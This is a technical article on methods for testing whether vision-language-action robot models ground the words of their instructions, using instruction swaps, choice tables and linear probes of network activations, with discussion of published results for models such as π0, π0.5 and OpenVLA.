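| π0 | Contact | 70.9 / 37.1 | 6.0 / 59.4 | 20.4 / 83.1 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 28.8 / 63.0 |
| π0 | Completion | 34.4 / 19.1 | 0.0 / 45.0 | 1.1 / 63.1 | 2.7 / 52.9 | 9.6 / 45.0 |
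| π0.5 | Contact | 39.3 / 61.3 | 11.4 / 68.8 | 51.6 / 58.4 | 20.7 / 74.0 | 30.8 / 65.6 |
| π0.5 | Completion | 24.4 / 56.9 | 5.8 / 66.8 | 15.8 / 50.4 | 6.9 / 69.6 | 13.2 / 60.9 |

OpenVLA-OFT kept doing the old task almost regardless of the instruction. Results for π0 and its successor, π0.5, were more mixed. On CF-Spatial, π0 touched the named object nearly twice as often as the one from the old task, and did better than π0.5.

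Completion rates overstate how strongly π0.5 favours the old object. On average it touched the old object about twice as often as the named one, but it completed the old task more than four times as often as the new one. It finished the old task in about 93% of the trials in which it touched the old object, and the new task in about 43% of the trials in which it touched the named object. The arm had practised only the old movement, so much of the difference in completion comes from skill rather than from which object it chose.

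Contact has a different weakness, because an arm can touch both objects in one trial or neither. On CF-Long, the two contact rates for π0.5 add up to 110%, so the gripper touched both objects in at least a tenth of the trials. On CF-Object, the rates for π0 add up to only 65.4%, so it touched neither in at least a third of the trials. The trials where it touched neither could matter for a diagnosis, because Zhang and colleagues found that π0 goes to where the named object stood in training. In a new scene, that place may hold a third object, and Fang and colleagues' two columns leave out contact with it.

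The first object the arm commits to is the best record for choosing between explanations, because it gives exactly one entry per trial. The experimenter has to define commitment in advance. Zhang and colleagues used the place where the gripper first closed, which is easy to detect and comes before any difficulty with lifting or placing. Contact and completion are still worth recording, since an arm that commits to the right object and then fails has a problem with execution.

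### Synonyms and absent objects

Swapping in a synonym should not change which object an agent chooses, but if it changes the misbound arm's choice, that is informative. If every demonstration used "red" and none used "scarlet", robot training may have tied "red" to cylinders while "scarlet" kept its meaning from web training. The arm might then fetch the red cube when told to "pick up the scarlet block", which would suggest both that it can act on the colour and that the fault is specific to one word. If it fetches the cylinder for "scarlet" as well, the result is harder to interpret, because the faulty association may have spread between words that the network represents in similar ways, or the arm may choose the cylinder in this scene by default, whatever the instruction.

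*LIBERO-PRO* tests paraphrases separately from changes of task, because an agent should act the same after a paraphrase and differently after a change of task. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 mostly failed when the task changed, while the effect of a paraphrase depended on the model and the group of tasks. A drop in success after a paraphrase shows that the agent depends on particular wording. To find out whether a word has acquired the wrong meaning, the experimenter still needs to know what the arm picked up instead of the named object.

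An instruction can also name something that isn't there, such as a yellow block. No choice is then correct, and a person would probably ask what was meant. The demonstrations that robots learn from rarely show anyone declining a request. *Clutter-Resistant Vision–Language–Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) lists rejecting such instructions among the abilities its added perception module provides, which suggests that developers can't assume a model will do it. The arm's failure to stop is therefore weak evidence about how it interprets any word, but which object it chooses is useful evidence. If "yellow" sends it to the blue cylinder, the cylinder may be the scene default.

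*LIBERO-PRO* also tested an absent object, but changed the scene rather than the instruction, which was to put the salad dressing in the basket. When the bottle was removed, the arm closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When a can of alphabet soup replaced the bottle, the arm took the soup. These examples come from a single task and are reported without counts. They show that the arm went to a familiar place regardless of what was there, which could be explained equally well by a scene default or by a name tied to a place.

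### Contradictions

A contradiction changes a word so that the instruction no longer fits the scene. *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ICBench, a benchmark that does this in four ways. It gives the object a wrong attribute ("pick up the white bowl" when the bowl is black), gives the destination a wrong attribute, does both, or replaces the spatial relation with an impossible one, such as "under the cabinet" for "on the cabinet". The researchers count how often the robot still completes the original task. Their Linguistic Grounding Score is the success rate with the normal instruction minus the rate with the contradictory one. A score near zero means the contradiction had little effect.

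Zhang, Zhu and colleagues ran 50 trials on each of 30 LIBERO tasks and found that contradictory instructions mostly changed the success rate by close to zero. For π0.5 on the LIBERO-Spatial tasks, no contradiction lowered success by more than 1.2 percentage points, which is within sampling error for 500 trials. The largest drop was 19.4 points, for π0 on LIBERO-Goal when the instruction contained an impossible spatial relation. They call the pattern "linguistic blindness" and conclude that vision dominates the choice of action.

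The results for LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene, support a narrower conclusion. The table compares the ICBench success rates with those Fang and colleagues measured without any instruction.

| Instruction on LIBERO-Goal | π0 | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Wrong attribute for the object | 90.2% | 93.8% | 97.8% |
| Wrong attribute for the destination | 84.4% | 90.4% | 98.2% |
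| Both attributes wrong | 88.2% | 94.2% | 98.4% |
| Impossible spatial relation | 76.4% | 93.6% | 90.2% |
| No instruction | 3.4% | 10.2% | 10.0% |

All three models needed the instruction to know which task to do, but they didn't need the altered word, because the remaining words still identified one of the ten tasks. "Put the wine bottle under the cabinet", for example, closely resembles only one training instruction. High success under a contradiction therefore shows that the agent doesn't depend on the changed word in that sentence, but not whether it ignores the other words.

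An instruction that contradicts the scene also leaves the agent with no matching object to choose. If the only bowl is black, a helpful person asked for the "white bowl" might fetch it anyway, and so could an agent that understands "white" perfectly. With a white bowl beside the black one, the same instruction would be an ordinary attribute swap, and the arm's choice would show whether "white" had any effect.

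Negation is a sharper contradiction because the instruction forbids the task it describes. When Grant and colleagues put "do not" before the task, π0.5 still completed it in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 26 of 30 for the normal wording in the same run, a difference well within chance. The model evidently did not act on the negation, but little in its training would have taught it what "do not" requires, and all the words naming the task were still present.

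### Nonsense and missing instructions

The remaining replacements remove the instruction's meaning. With no instruction, an agent can only follow the scene, so its behaviour shows its scene default, if it has one. Fang and colleagues removed the language input from three models, and Grant and colleagues gave two of the same models an empty string. With normal instructions, success was at least 85% in every case. Without them, the success rates were as follows.

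| Task group | π0, Fang | π0.5, Fang | π0.5, Grant | OpenVLA-OFT, Fang | OpenVLA-OFT, Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 28.0% | 68.2% | 55.0% | 83.2% | 58.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 26.8% | 56.6% | 31.6% | 98.2% | 96.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 3.4% | 10.2% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| LIBERO-Long | 15.6% | 71.6% | 56.6% | 85.0% | not reported |

In both studies, success stayed well above zero where the scene alone revealed the task and collapsed on LIBERO-Goal, where it didn't. But their success rates for π0.5 on LIBERO-Object differ by 25 percentage points. The studies may have used different copies of the model, and they differed in how they removed the instruction and set the starting positions. A single percentage is therefore only a rough guide, and experimenters should try more than one way of removing the instruction.

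An instruction can be replaced with nonsense instead of being left empty, as *LIBERO-PRO* did with "xxx". An empty instruction is unfamiliar input for most models, so a failure may reflect the odd input rather than the loss of meaning. Replacing only the nouns in a sentence stays closer still to normal input. When Jiang and colleagues substituted random nouns, π0.5 completed 96.6% of the original LIBERO-Object tasks, compared with 64.9% for a random sentence.

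*LangForce* (2026) avoids the unfamiliar input by training a model without any instructions. On 24 simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, this model succeeded in 44.6% of trials, and a version trained with instructions succeeded in 47.8%. The comparison measures how much of the task a model can infer from the scene alone. It doesn't directly show whether a model trained with instructions ignores them, because that model may use the words even when it doesn't need them.

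### Reading a choice table

A choice table combines the results of several swaps, with one row per instruction and one column per object. It should also have a column for trials in which the arm chose nothing. In the made-up results below, the arm received each instruction 20 times in the scene with the red cube, the blue cylinder and the green ball. Each line condenses one choice table, and each cell shows how many times the arm took the cube, the cylinder and the ball, in that order.

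| Explanation | "Red" | "Green" | "Blue" | Invented word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct following | 18, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 18 | 1, 18, 1 | 6, 7, 7 |
| Scene default | 1, 18, 1 | 2, 17, 1 | 1, 18, 1 | 1, 18, 1 |
| "Red" tied to cylinders | 1, 18, 1 | 1, 1, 18 | 1, 18, 1 | 6, 7, 7 |
| "Red" never learned | 7, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 18 | 1, 18, 1 | 7, 7, 6 |

If the agent follows a scene default, the rows are the same for every instruction. If "red" is misbound, the rows differ, and the row for "red" consistently shows the wrong object. If a word is unlearned, its row is scattered while the others are orderly. The redirection rate alone would not distinguish a scene default from misbinding, because in both cases the agent fetches the red cube in 1 out of 20 trials when told "red".

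The invented word matters most when the scene itself also influences the arm's choice. Suppose the arm obeys "green" but takes the cylinder when it has nothing else to go on. If it never learned "red", it will take the cylinder after "red" too, and the first three columns will look exactly like misbinding. It would also take the cylinder after the invented word. To tell the two explanations apart, the experimenter needs a second scene in which the arm responds to the invented word by choosing a different object. In that scene, an arm that ties "red" to cylinders should still go to the cylinder after "red", while an arm that never learned "red" should go to the same object it chooses after the invented word.

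The distance between two rows measures how much a swap changed the agent's choices, whether or not the new choices are correct. A convenient version is d(w, w′) = ½ Σ_c |P(c | w, s) − P(c | w′, s)|, which runs from 0 for identical rows to 1 for rows with no choice in common. Between "red" and "green", the distance is 0.05 in the scene-default line and 0.85 in the misbinding line. Small samples rarely give exactly 0, even when the words have no effect. To see how large a distance chance can produce, the experimenter can shuffle the instruction labels among the recorded trials many times and recompute the distance each time.

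If the agent might have learned "red" as a position, the experimenter should make a second table from the same counterbalanced trials, with positions as the columns, and check whether the scattered responses in the "red" row become concentrated in one column.

Fang and colleagues published tables showing which objects a physical arm running π0.5 chose. In each scene, the model had learned one task from 20 demonstrations and two others from a single demonstration each. The table below shows how many times the arm attempted each object in two of the scenes, with ten trials per instruction. The first scene had three cans that differed only in appearance, and the second had three identical white cups.

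| Instruction | Attempts on each object |
|---|---|
| "Pick up the coke" | Coke 10, Sprite 0, Fanta 0 |
| "Pick up the sprite" | Coke 0, Sprite 10, Fanta 0 |
| "Pick up the fanta" | Coke 1, Sprite 0, Fanta 9 |
| "Pick up the cup in the middle" | Middle 10, left 0, right 0 |
| "Pick up the cup on the left" | Middle 8, left 2, right 0 |
| "Pick up the cup on the right" | Middle 7, left 0, right 3 |

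In the can rows, the arm followed the instruction almost perfectly, even though two of the three brands had only one demonstration each. In the cup rows, its behavior was close to a scene default of choosing the middle cup. Ten trials per row are too few to rule out that "left" and "right" had no effect on how often it chose a different cup. But all five times it did, it went to the side named in the instruction, which would happen about 3% of the time if the side were random (0.5⁵). Most likely, both words are bound roughly correctly, but the default to the middle cup usually overrides them. If "left" were misbound, the instruction would have sent the arm consistently to one of the other cups.

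### An average that looks like guessing

*Nouns, Not Modifiers* shows why each word needs its own row. The study tested OpenVLA in 20 simulated scenes, each with two cans and a third object as a distractor. Each scene had six instructions: two named a specific object, two identified a can by its distance, and two identified a can by which side it was on. Accuracy was 90.0% when the instruction named the object, 52.5% for distance and 47.5% for side. The last two figures are close to the 50% expected from an agent that understands "can" but guesses which one.

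Random guessing does not explain the results for the side words. The 47.5% accuracy is the average of 15% for "left" (3 of 20 trials) and 80% for "right" (16 of 20). An agent choosing between the cans at random would get three or fewer trials right in only about one of every 800 such 20-trial tests.

The published figures are enough to estimate the choice table. In the study, 93% of failures were reaches for the wrong can. If that share holds for each word, the 20 trials per word came out roughly like this.

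| Instruction | Left-hand can | Right-hand can | Third object |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Left" | 3 | about 16 | about 1 |
| "Right" | about 4 | 16 | about 0 |

The arm took the right-hand can about 80% of the time under either word. The estimate for "left" depends little on the assumption, because the study's failures include only about three reaches for the distractor. Even if all three had happened under "left", the arm would still have taken the right-hand can in 14 of the 20 trials.

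The small number of scenes creates more doubt. For 16 trials out of 20, the 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 92%. The estimated difference between the two words is close to zero, but its interval extends roughly 25 percentage points in either direction, so the test could miss a modest effect of the words. Because every scene received both words, comparing the choices scene by scene would narrow that interval.

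The paper describes the result as a rightward default, which fits the nearly identical rows. Two rows can't quite establish this, though, because training might have tied both words to the right-hand side. A third instruction, "pick up the can", would help. If the arm still took the right-hand can about 80% of the time, neither side word would be needed to explain the preference. If it split evenly between the cans, the side words would be causing the rightward preference.

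The diagnosis applies to the side words, not to OpenVLA's use of language in general. If the two instructions that named an object named different ones, an agent that ignored the words could have averaged at most 50% on them, far below OpenVLA's 90%. The 52.5% for the distance words could come from another default or from guessing, and telling these apart would require separate results for the two instructions.

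### Words that start a movement without directing it

An instruction can be necessary for the arm to act without affecting where it goes. Grant and colleagues argue that this is true of π0.5. On LIBERO-Object, its success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% when the prompt was empty, so the prompt clearly affected performance. They then changed the object's name while keeping the scene fixed, and recorded where the arm was at the end of each trial.

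Grant and colleagues compared the final positions with an analysis of variance. Its F statistic is the ratio of the variation between groups of trials to the variation within them, and should be about 1 if the groups differ only by chance. On LIBERO-Object, with 220 trials and 11 object names, F(10, 209) was 1.27 (p = 0.247), and the name accounted for 5.7% of the variation in final position. On LIBERO-Goal, with 180 trials, F was 0.30. On LIBERO-Spatial, F was 2.20 (p = 0.067) and the name accounted for 16.9% of the variation, but they had only 60 trials there and consider the test too weak to settle the matter. They conclude that π0.5 needs an object name to engage with the task, but that the name does not determine where it goes.

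The arm's final position is a poor measure of whether it fetched the object named in the instruction. Every LIBERO-Object task ends with the arm putting something into the basket, so an arm that always fetched the right object would finish in the same place as one that fetched the same object every time. A similar problem may affect LIBERO-Goal if the new instruction changed the object name but kept the destination.

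The place where the gripper first closes is a better guide. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, which also used LIBERO-Object, this measure showed that the object name did affect where π0.5 reached, though it usually reached for a memorized location.

SmolVLA fits the description better. Grant and colleagues' copy succeeded in 89.2% of LIBERO-Object trials with the correct prompt and in none of 500 with an empty one. In a smaller check, it succeeded in 11 of 12 trials with the true instruction and in none of 12 with an empty, one-token or irrelevant prompt. These results are not enough to show that SmolVLA follows its instructions closely. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, it mostly went to the scene's usual target place despite a valid instruction for a different object. If the two copies behave alike, SmolVLA needs a familiar kind of sentence before it will carry out a task, but the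 scene mostly determines which task it carries out.

In a choice table, such an agent would have nearly identical rows for all valid instructions, but most of its empty-prompt trials would fall in the "no choice" column. The empty prompt is therefore a poor baseline for judging whether "red" means anything to the agent. A better baseline is an ordinary sentence with an invented word in place of "red", scored by the first object the arm commits to.

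## Probing for what the agent sees and what it was told

A choice table can show that the agent consistently reaches for cylinders when told "red". To call this misbinding, the experimenter also needs evidence that the agent perceives the cube's colour. Linear probes provide part of that evidence by testing what information a simple formula can recover from the network's activations.

### Fitting a probe

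To fit a probe, the experimenter runs the agent's network on many scenes and instructions, records the activations at one layer, and labels each recording with the property in question, such as the colour of a block. The network's own weights don't change. If h is a recording of d activations, the probe computes

ŷ = wᵀh + b,

where w holds one weight per activation and b is a constant. Fitting means choosing w and b so that ŷ comes as close as possible to the labels. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, used this formula on π0.5 to estimate how much of a task remained. For a yes-or-no label, the probe passes the result through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns it into a probability. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, did this with OpenVLA.

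A probe's accuracy is meaningful only on recordings it was not trained on, because a linear probe on OpenVLA's 4,096 activations per recording can almost always fit any labels, even random ones, for up to 4,097 recordings. Ridge regression reduces the risk of overfitting by minimising Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖², where λ sets the penalty on large weights.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a careful probing procedure in *MotionMEM*. They gave π0.5 a memory of earlier motion and probed it for the robot's next move in a task where the robot had to retrace a route. They split 200 episodes into five groups and predicted the moves in each group with a ridge probe fitted to the other four. Before fitting, they reduced the activations to the 64 directions of greatest variance. They chose the penalty and the layer using only the training episodes, and weighted every episode equally in the result, regardless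 of length.

### Attribute, word and target position

One trial can have three labels. If the red cube is on the right and the instruction is "pick up the red block", the cube's attribute label is "red", the word label is "red" and the target-position label is "right". Only the target-position label depends on both the image and the instruction, so only the probe for that label tests whether the network has connected the word with something in the scene.

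Neither the image nor the instruction alone should reveal the target's position. Suppose the experimenter uses all six arrangements of the cube, cylinder and ball, and asks for each object equally often in each arrangement. For any given instruction or any given image, the target is then equally often on the left, in the centre and on the right. Either input alone therefore leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of uncertainty about the position, while the two together leave none.

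A linear probe can't connect the word in the instruction to the matching block by itself. Suppose image 1 has a red block on the left and a green block on the right, and image 2 has them reversed. The probe should output a positive number when the target is on the left and a negative number when it is on the right. If the activations only held image information alongside word information, the output would be a sum, f(image) + g(word). This sum should be positive for image 1 with "red" and image 2 with "green", and negative for image 1 with "green" and image 2 with "red". But adding the outputs within each pair gives the same total, f(1) + f(2) + g(red) + g(green), which can't be both positive and negative. The probe can therefore get at most three of the four cases right.

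In a balanced design with two objects, accuracy clearly above 75% means the network had already combined word and image. A more flexible probe could combine them itself, so its success would reveal less about the network.

### Why a successful word probe proves little

A word probe fitted to the instruction tokens will nearly always succeed, because the word is part of the input and later layers usually preserve it. It would succeed on an agent that follows instructions, one with a scene default, and one that ties "red" to cylinders, and probably on a network with random weights too.

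The target probe that Jiang and colleagues fitted to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 is a word probe in this sense. They paired each of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes with six instructions and trained the probe to identify the named object from the activations of the instruction, so the label changed when "milk" replaced "ketchup". The probe's near-perfect accuracy rules out the possibility that the models kept fetching the old object because the new name was lost on the way through the network. It does not show that the models had linked the name to anything in the image.

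Jiang and colleagues also fitted a probe for the scene to the same activations. A successful scene probe can show that information from the image has reached the instruction tokens, but it doesn't establish binding, because the activations could encode the identities of both the scene and the named object without encoding the object's location.

A word probe is more useful when it fails than when it succeeds. If it succeeds at the instruction tokens but fails throughout the action expert, the word may never reach the part of the network that produces movement. Grant and colleagues found a rough division of this kind in several VLAs. They could recover the goal from the vision-language layers and the robot's changing state from the action layers.

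### Where to look in the network

The best tokens to probe depend on how information moves through the network. In OpenVLA, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, and the image patches come before the instruction. The activations at the patches therefore can't depend on the instruction, and a target-position probe fitted there would fail even if the agent followed the instruction. The experimenter has to probe the instruction tokens or later ones.

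*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in MolmoBot, a VLA trained in simulated houses. The researchers moved the target object around the surface it stood on and fitted a ridge probe to its coordinates. At layer 21, the probe explained 75% of the variation in position (R² = 0.75) in houses it had not been fitted to. Some of that accuracy could come from recognising the room, since targets stand in different places in different houses, so the researchers also subtracted each house's average position to measure only movement within a house.

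By this stricter measure, the probe did no better than guessing the average at the instruction and final tokens until layer 12. It did best at layers 18 to 21, and the action expert contained the target's position only from layer 18 onwards. The image patches contained little information about the position at any layer. The network apparently computes the target's position at the later tokens and then passes it to the action expert. But the experiment moved the target without changing which object the instruction named. A network that located the same object under any instruction would have produced a similar result, so an instruction swap is needed to show that the word selects the object.

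In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a target-position probe with instruction swaps. They studied world action models, which predict future video along with the robot's movements. Their models feed the instruction directly into the activations at the image patches, so the patches are a sensible place to probe. They used 256 scenes with 515 instructions and checked that the first image was pixel-identical across all instructions for a scene. For each patch that showed an object, the probe predicted whether that object was the instructed target.

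One study compared two versions of a model called OpenWAM. The original mostly ignored changes to the instruction. The second was trained further on demonstrations that paired the same scene with different instructions, which raised its success rate in new scenes from 11% to 48%. The probe's accuracy, averaged over 30 layers and nine reading points in each, was 51.5% for the original and 77.5% for the second version.

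Nearly all the scenes had two candidate objects, so a probe that ignored the instruction would score exactly 50% when both instructions counted equally. The 75% limit for separate word and image information also applies here. The retrained model's average exceeded that limit, so it had combined the two. The original model's average was barely above 50%, but a few of the 270 reading points in that average may have scored higher, and Ji and colleagues conclude that both versions encode the target.

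They attribute the low score to a signal that is present but weak. When the instruction names object A, the difference between the activations at A and those at object B is U + I, and when it names B, the difference is U − I. U is the part that stays the same, and I is the part that reverses with the instruction. A probe with weights w ranks the objects correctly under both instructions only if wᵀI > |wᵀU|. At layer 8 of one OpenWAM model, the average I had a length of 3.4 and the average U a length of 26.1, so a probe would have to pick up the small component while almost ignoring the large one. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

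Averaging over tokens can further weaken a weak signal. Bhardwaj and colleagues averaged activations over all tokens, which suits a property of the whole episode, such as progress. In Ji and colleagues' images, however, the target covered about 7 of 80 patches, so averaging over the whole image would dilute a mark on the target more than tenfold. A probe for an attribute such as "red" needs an average over only the patches that show the block being probed, so that the attribute refers to a particular object.

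The timing of the recording also matters, because once the gripper hovers over the cylinder, the image itself shows where the arm is going. Recording the first image, before the arm moves, avoids this problem.

### Splitting and balancing the data

Consecutive frames of an episode are almost identical, so each episode has to go entirely into either the training set or the test set. When probing for target position, it is safer to hold out whole scenes as well, so that the probe can't rely on a remembered layout.

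An attribute probe also needs to be tested on combinations of attributes that were missing from its training data. If all the red blocks in that data are cylinders, the probe may learn to label cylinders as red, which is the same mistake it is meant to investigate in the agent. The experimenter can train the probe on several colours and shapes but leave out red cubes, then test it on red cubes and on cubes of other colours. With three colours and three shapes, each of the nine combinations can be left out in turn. The arm doesn't have to move, because the network only needs to process pictures of the table.

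Another way to separate two correlated properties is to break the link at test time. The MolmoBot researchers fitted a probe for whether the gripper was touching the target, and it was right 91.3% of the time in ordinary episodes. But contact usually happens at a particular stage of the task, so the probe might have been detecting the stage instead. To check, the researchers moved the object into the gripper too early, or out of it during a grasp, and the probe still did well above chance. A probe for the stage of the task did worse on a similar test. When the researchers froze the arm while it was reaching, this probe's output shifted towards "grasping", probably because the arm stops when it grasps in the demonstrations.

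How to interpret a probe's accuracy depends on the class balance. In Ji and colleagues' data, the average image had about 7 target patches, 7 patches of other objects and 66 patches of background. A probe that always answered "not the target" would have been right for 91.1% of all patches. Ji and colleagues therefore left out the background and averaged the accuracy on target patches with the accuracy on patches of other objects. Always answering "not the target" scores 50% on this measure.

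Scoring trials in pairs is stricter than scoring them individually. Fu and colleagues paired moments with nearly identical images but different labels, and counted a pair as correct only if the probe got both right. Instruction swaps produce such pairs. A probe that ignores the instruction gives the same answer for both trials in a pair, so it scores 0% instead of 50%.

### Controls for high accuracy

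Lu and colleagues' study of OpenVLA shows why high probe accuracy needs a baseline. They recorded five successful episodes of each of the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, in which the robot picks up one of two black bowls and puts it on a plate. At each of the network's 33 layers, counting the input embeddings as the first, they fitted one probe for object states and another for action states. The object probe predicted up to 224 yes-or-no labels, such as whether the bowl was on the plate, and the action probe predicted up to 12, such as whether the robot had grasped the bowl or should move towards it.

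Probe accuracy was above 0.90 at most layers for both kinds of label, but clearly lower at the first layer. Lu and colleagues had expected object states to appear in earlier layers than action states, but did not find this. They suggest that the task was too easy for the probes because the scenes varied so little.

The accuracies are hard to interpret for other reasons. Lu and colleagues removed labels that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames, but did not balance the rest. For a label that is true in 5% of frames, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. The instructions also describe where the bowl stands, for example between the plate and the ramekin, and the other objects start in the same places in every task. A probe that recovered only the instruction could therefore predict many of the labels for the starting layout without any information from the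 image.

Four controls can expose such problems:

- **Raw pixels:** fit the same kind of probe to the image before it enters the network.
- **Text alone:** fit it to the words of the instruction, without the image.
- **Untrained network:** fit it to the activations of a network with the same design but random weights.
- **Random labels:** fit it to labels that have nothing to do with the property.

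The table shows roughly what to expect from the first three in a balanced design, where "chance" means the score from guessing.

| Control | Colour of a block | Word in the instruction | Position of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | High | Chance | Chance |
| Text alone | Chance | Perfect | Chance |
| Untrained network | Often high | High | Usually low, but not always |

Colour is easy to recover from pixels, so an attribute probe that succeeds in an early layer mostly shows that the colour was visible in the image. Success in the later layers, or in the action expert, is more relevant because it shows that the colour information reaches a point where the network could use it to choose a movement. For target position, a text-only score above chance means the design has a flaw, such as the one in LIBERO-Spatial. The comparison with an untrained network matters because random weights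 also mix word and image to some extent, and a target-position probe may pick up on that mixing rather than on anything the agent has learned.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the random-label control for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word a random label, kept that label wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. Since the labels had no meaning, the probe could succeed only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

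For the arm, the experimenter could assign a random "target" to each combination of scene and instruction and keep it fixed over repeated recordings. If the real probe then scores 95% and the control probe 90%, selectivity is only 5 percentage points, and memorisation could explain most of the real score. The control is informative only if the same combinations appear in both training and test data, because a probe cannot predict random labels for combinations it was not trained on. For the same reason, holding out combinations also guards against memorisation.

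Sometimes a probe result needs a more specific baseline than chance. In Fu and colleagues' test, there were four possible next moves, so chance was 25%. The time elapsed in the episode predicted the move correctly 26% of the time, tokens with no access to the memory 38%, and the information that the action tokens took from the memory 67%. The gain from the memory is therefore better measured from 38% than from 25%. For a target-position probe, the equivalent baseline uses activations from the same scenes under a blank instruction.

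### From the backbone to the action layers

Fitting a probe at every layer shows which layers a property can be recovered from. Kachaev and colleagues did this for the VLAs that answered questions by moving a cube onto one of two pictures. The label was the side the correct picture was on. Every question appeared both with the correct picture on the left and with it on the right, so the wording alone could not predict the side. The pictures alone might sometimes predict it, for instance if most questions about emotion asked for the more smiling face.

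They fitted a separate probe at each layer of the backbone and the action part, and also at each step in models that refine a movement over several steps. In the categories they examined, which included emotion and counting, accuracy was often above chance in the middle of the backbone and fell towards the layers that produce the action. They summarised this change as "retention", which compares the best accuracy above chance in the action layers with the best in the backbone.

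The published formula for retention contains a misprint. It has the action layers' accuracy both above and below the line, which would give almost exactly 1 for every model. The published values make sense if the backbone's accuracy belongs below the line:

Retention = (best action accuracy − 50) / (best backbone accuracy − 50).

| Model | Best in backbone | Best in action layers | Published retention | Recalculated |
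|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magma | 75.23% | 72.60% | 0.870 | 0.896 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 | 68.04% | 64.98% | 0.816 | 0.830 |
| SpatialVLA | 65.70% | 62.60% | 0.781 | 0.803 |
| OpenVLA | 68.71% | 64.61% | 0.770 | 0.781 |
| SmolVLA | 63.18% | 57.73% | 0.581 | 0.586 |
| π0 | 64.99% | 55.40% | 0.362 | 0.360 |

The small differences probably arise because the published figures average the ratios for the separate categories, whereas the recalculation divides the averages.

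Kachaev and colleagues interpret the decline as a bottleneck between what the model represents and what it does. For π0, the evidence is weaker than a retention of 0.36 suggests. Its best action layer scored 55.4%, but the best of many layers will exceed 50% by luck. If 18 unrelated probes with no information were tested on 300 episodes, the most that a typical category provides, the best would score about 55% on average. Real layers resemble one another, which makes the effect smaller, but a smaller test set would make it larger. Fu and colleagues avoided the problem by using the training episodes to choose the layer.

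Low retention is also hard to interpret because the probe predicted the correct side rather than the side the model chose. If π0's action layers contained only the side it was about to choose, the probe would be right about as often as π0 was, which was 48% to 51% of the time in the emotion, attribute, state and counting categories. Low retention would then reflect π0's poor choices without explaining them. Magma is different because the probe on its action layers predicted the correct side up to 72.6% of the time, although the model chose correctly in only about 61% of trials in those categories. A second probe for the chosen side would help to show whether π0's action layers contain only its choice.

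### A probe that picks out the wrong object

The distinction between the instructed and the chosen object also matters for misbinding. If training tied "red" to cylinders, the network may mark the blue cylinder as the target, just as it normally marks the correct object. To test for this, the experimenter first uses choice tables to find words that the arm follows, such as "green" and "blue". The experimenter then fits the target-position probe only to trials with those words, over all six arrangements and before the arm moves, and applies it unchanged to trials with "red".

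Leaving "red" trials out of the fitting is important because a probe trained on them, with the cube labelled as the target, might detect a trace of the correct meaning that the backbone kept from web training but that has no effect on the arm. Whether such a trace exists is worth knowing, but testing for it requires a separate probe.

The made-up results below show how often, in 20 trials each, the arm and the probe would pick the cube, the cylinder and the ball, in that order.

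| Explanation | Arm, "red" | Probe, "red" | Arm, "green" | Probe, "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct following | 18, 1, 1 | 17, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 18 | 1, 2, 17 |
| "Red" tied to cylinders, cylinder marked as target | 1, 18, 1 | 2, 17, 1 | 1, 1, 18 | 1, 2, 17 |
| "Red" tied to cylinders, cube marked as target | 1, 18, 1 | 17, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 18 | 1, 2, 17 |
| Scene default overrides a correct mark | 1, 18, 1 | 17, 2, 1 | 1, 18, 1 | 1, 2, 17 |
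| "Red" never learned | 7, 6, 7 | 7, 7, 6 | 1, 1, 18 | 1, 2, 17 |

The second row is the clearest sign of misbinding, because the probe is wrong about "red" in the same way as the arm and right about "green". The third row could occur if the backbone connects "red" to the right colour but the action expert has learned its own association between the word and cylinders. A probe that picks the cube therefore doesn't rule out misbinding. On "red" trials alone, the third row looks the same as the scene default, and only the arm's response to "green" distinguishes them. If the arm follows no words in this scene, the experimenter has to fit the probe in other scenes where the arm does follow them.

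A probe may also give wrong answers for "red" because it doesn't work for words outside its training data. To check, the experimenter can leave another word that the arm follows, such as "yellow", out of the training data and see whether the probe still picks the yellow object. Transferring a probe from successes to failures has some precedent. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted their progress probe only to successful episodes, then used it to detect failures by flagging episodes whose estimated progress fell behind schedule. Given one failed and one successful episode, the probe's score ranked the failure as more suspicious about 79% of the time in simulation and 78% on a real robot.

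It is unclear whether anyone has run the full test on a word known to be misbound. Lu and colleagues used only successful episodes, in which the instructed and chosen objects are always the same. Ji and colleagues came closer by fitting their probe to a model that often chose the wrong object. If the model had consistently marked the wrong object, a probe fitted to correctly followed words would score well below 50%. The observed 51.5% better fits their explanation that a preference for one object in the scene overrides a weak signal from the instruction. But they fitted the probe to all the instructions, with the correct object as the label, and reported an average, so a few misbound words among hundreds could go unnoticed.

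Chen and colleagues provide the closest evidence that activations can reveal a wrong choice. They altered LIBERO-Goal instructions and used a readout of the activations at the image and instruction tokens to identify which familiar task π0.5 carried out. The readout identified the task in 34 of 45 cases, while similarity of wording identified it in 22, so the activations contained information about the wrong task beyond what the wording provided. However, the readout identified a whole task, not the effect of a single word.

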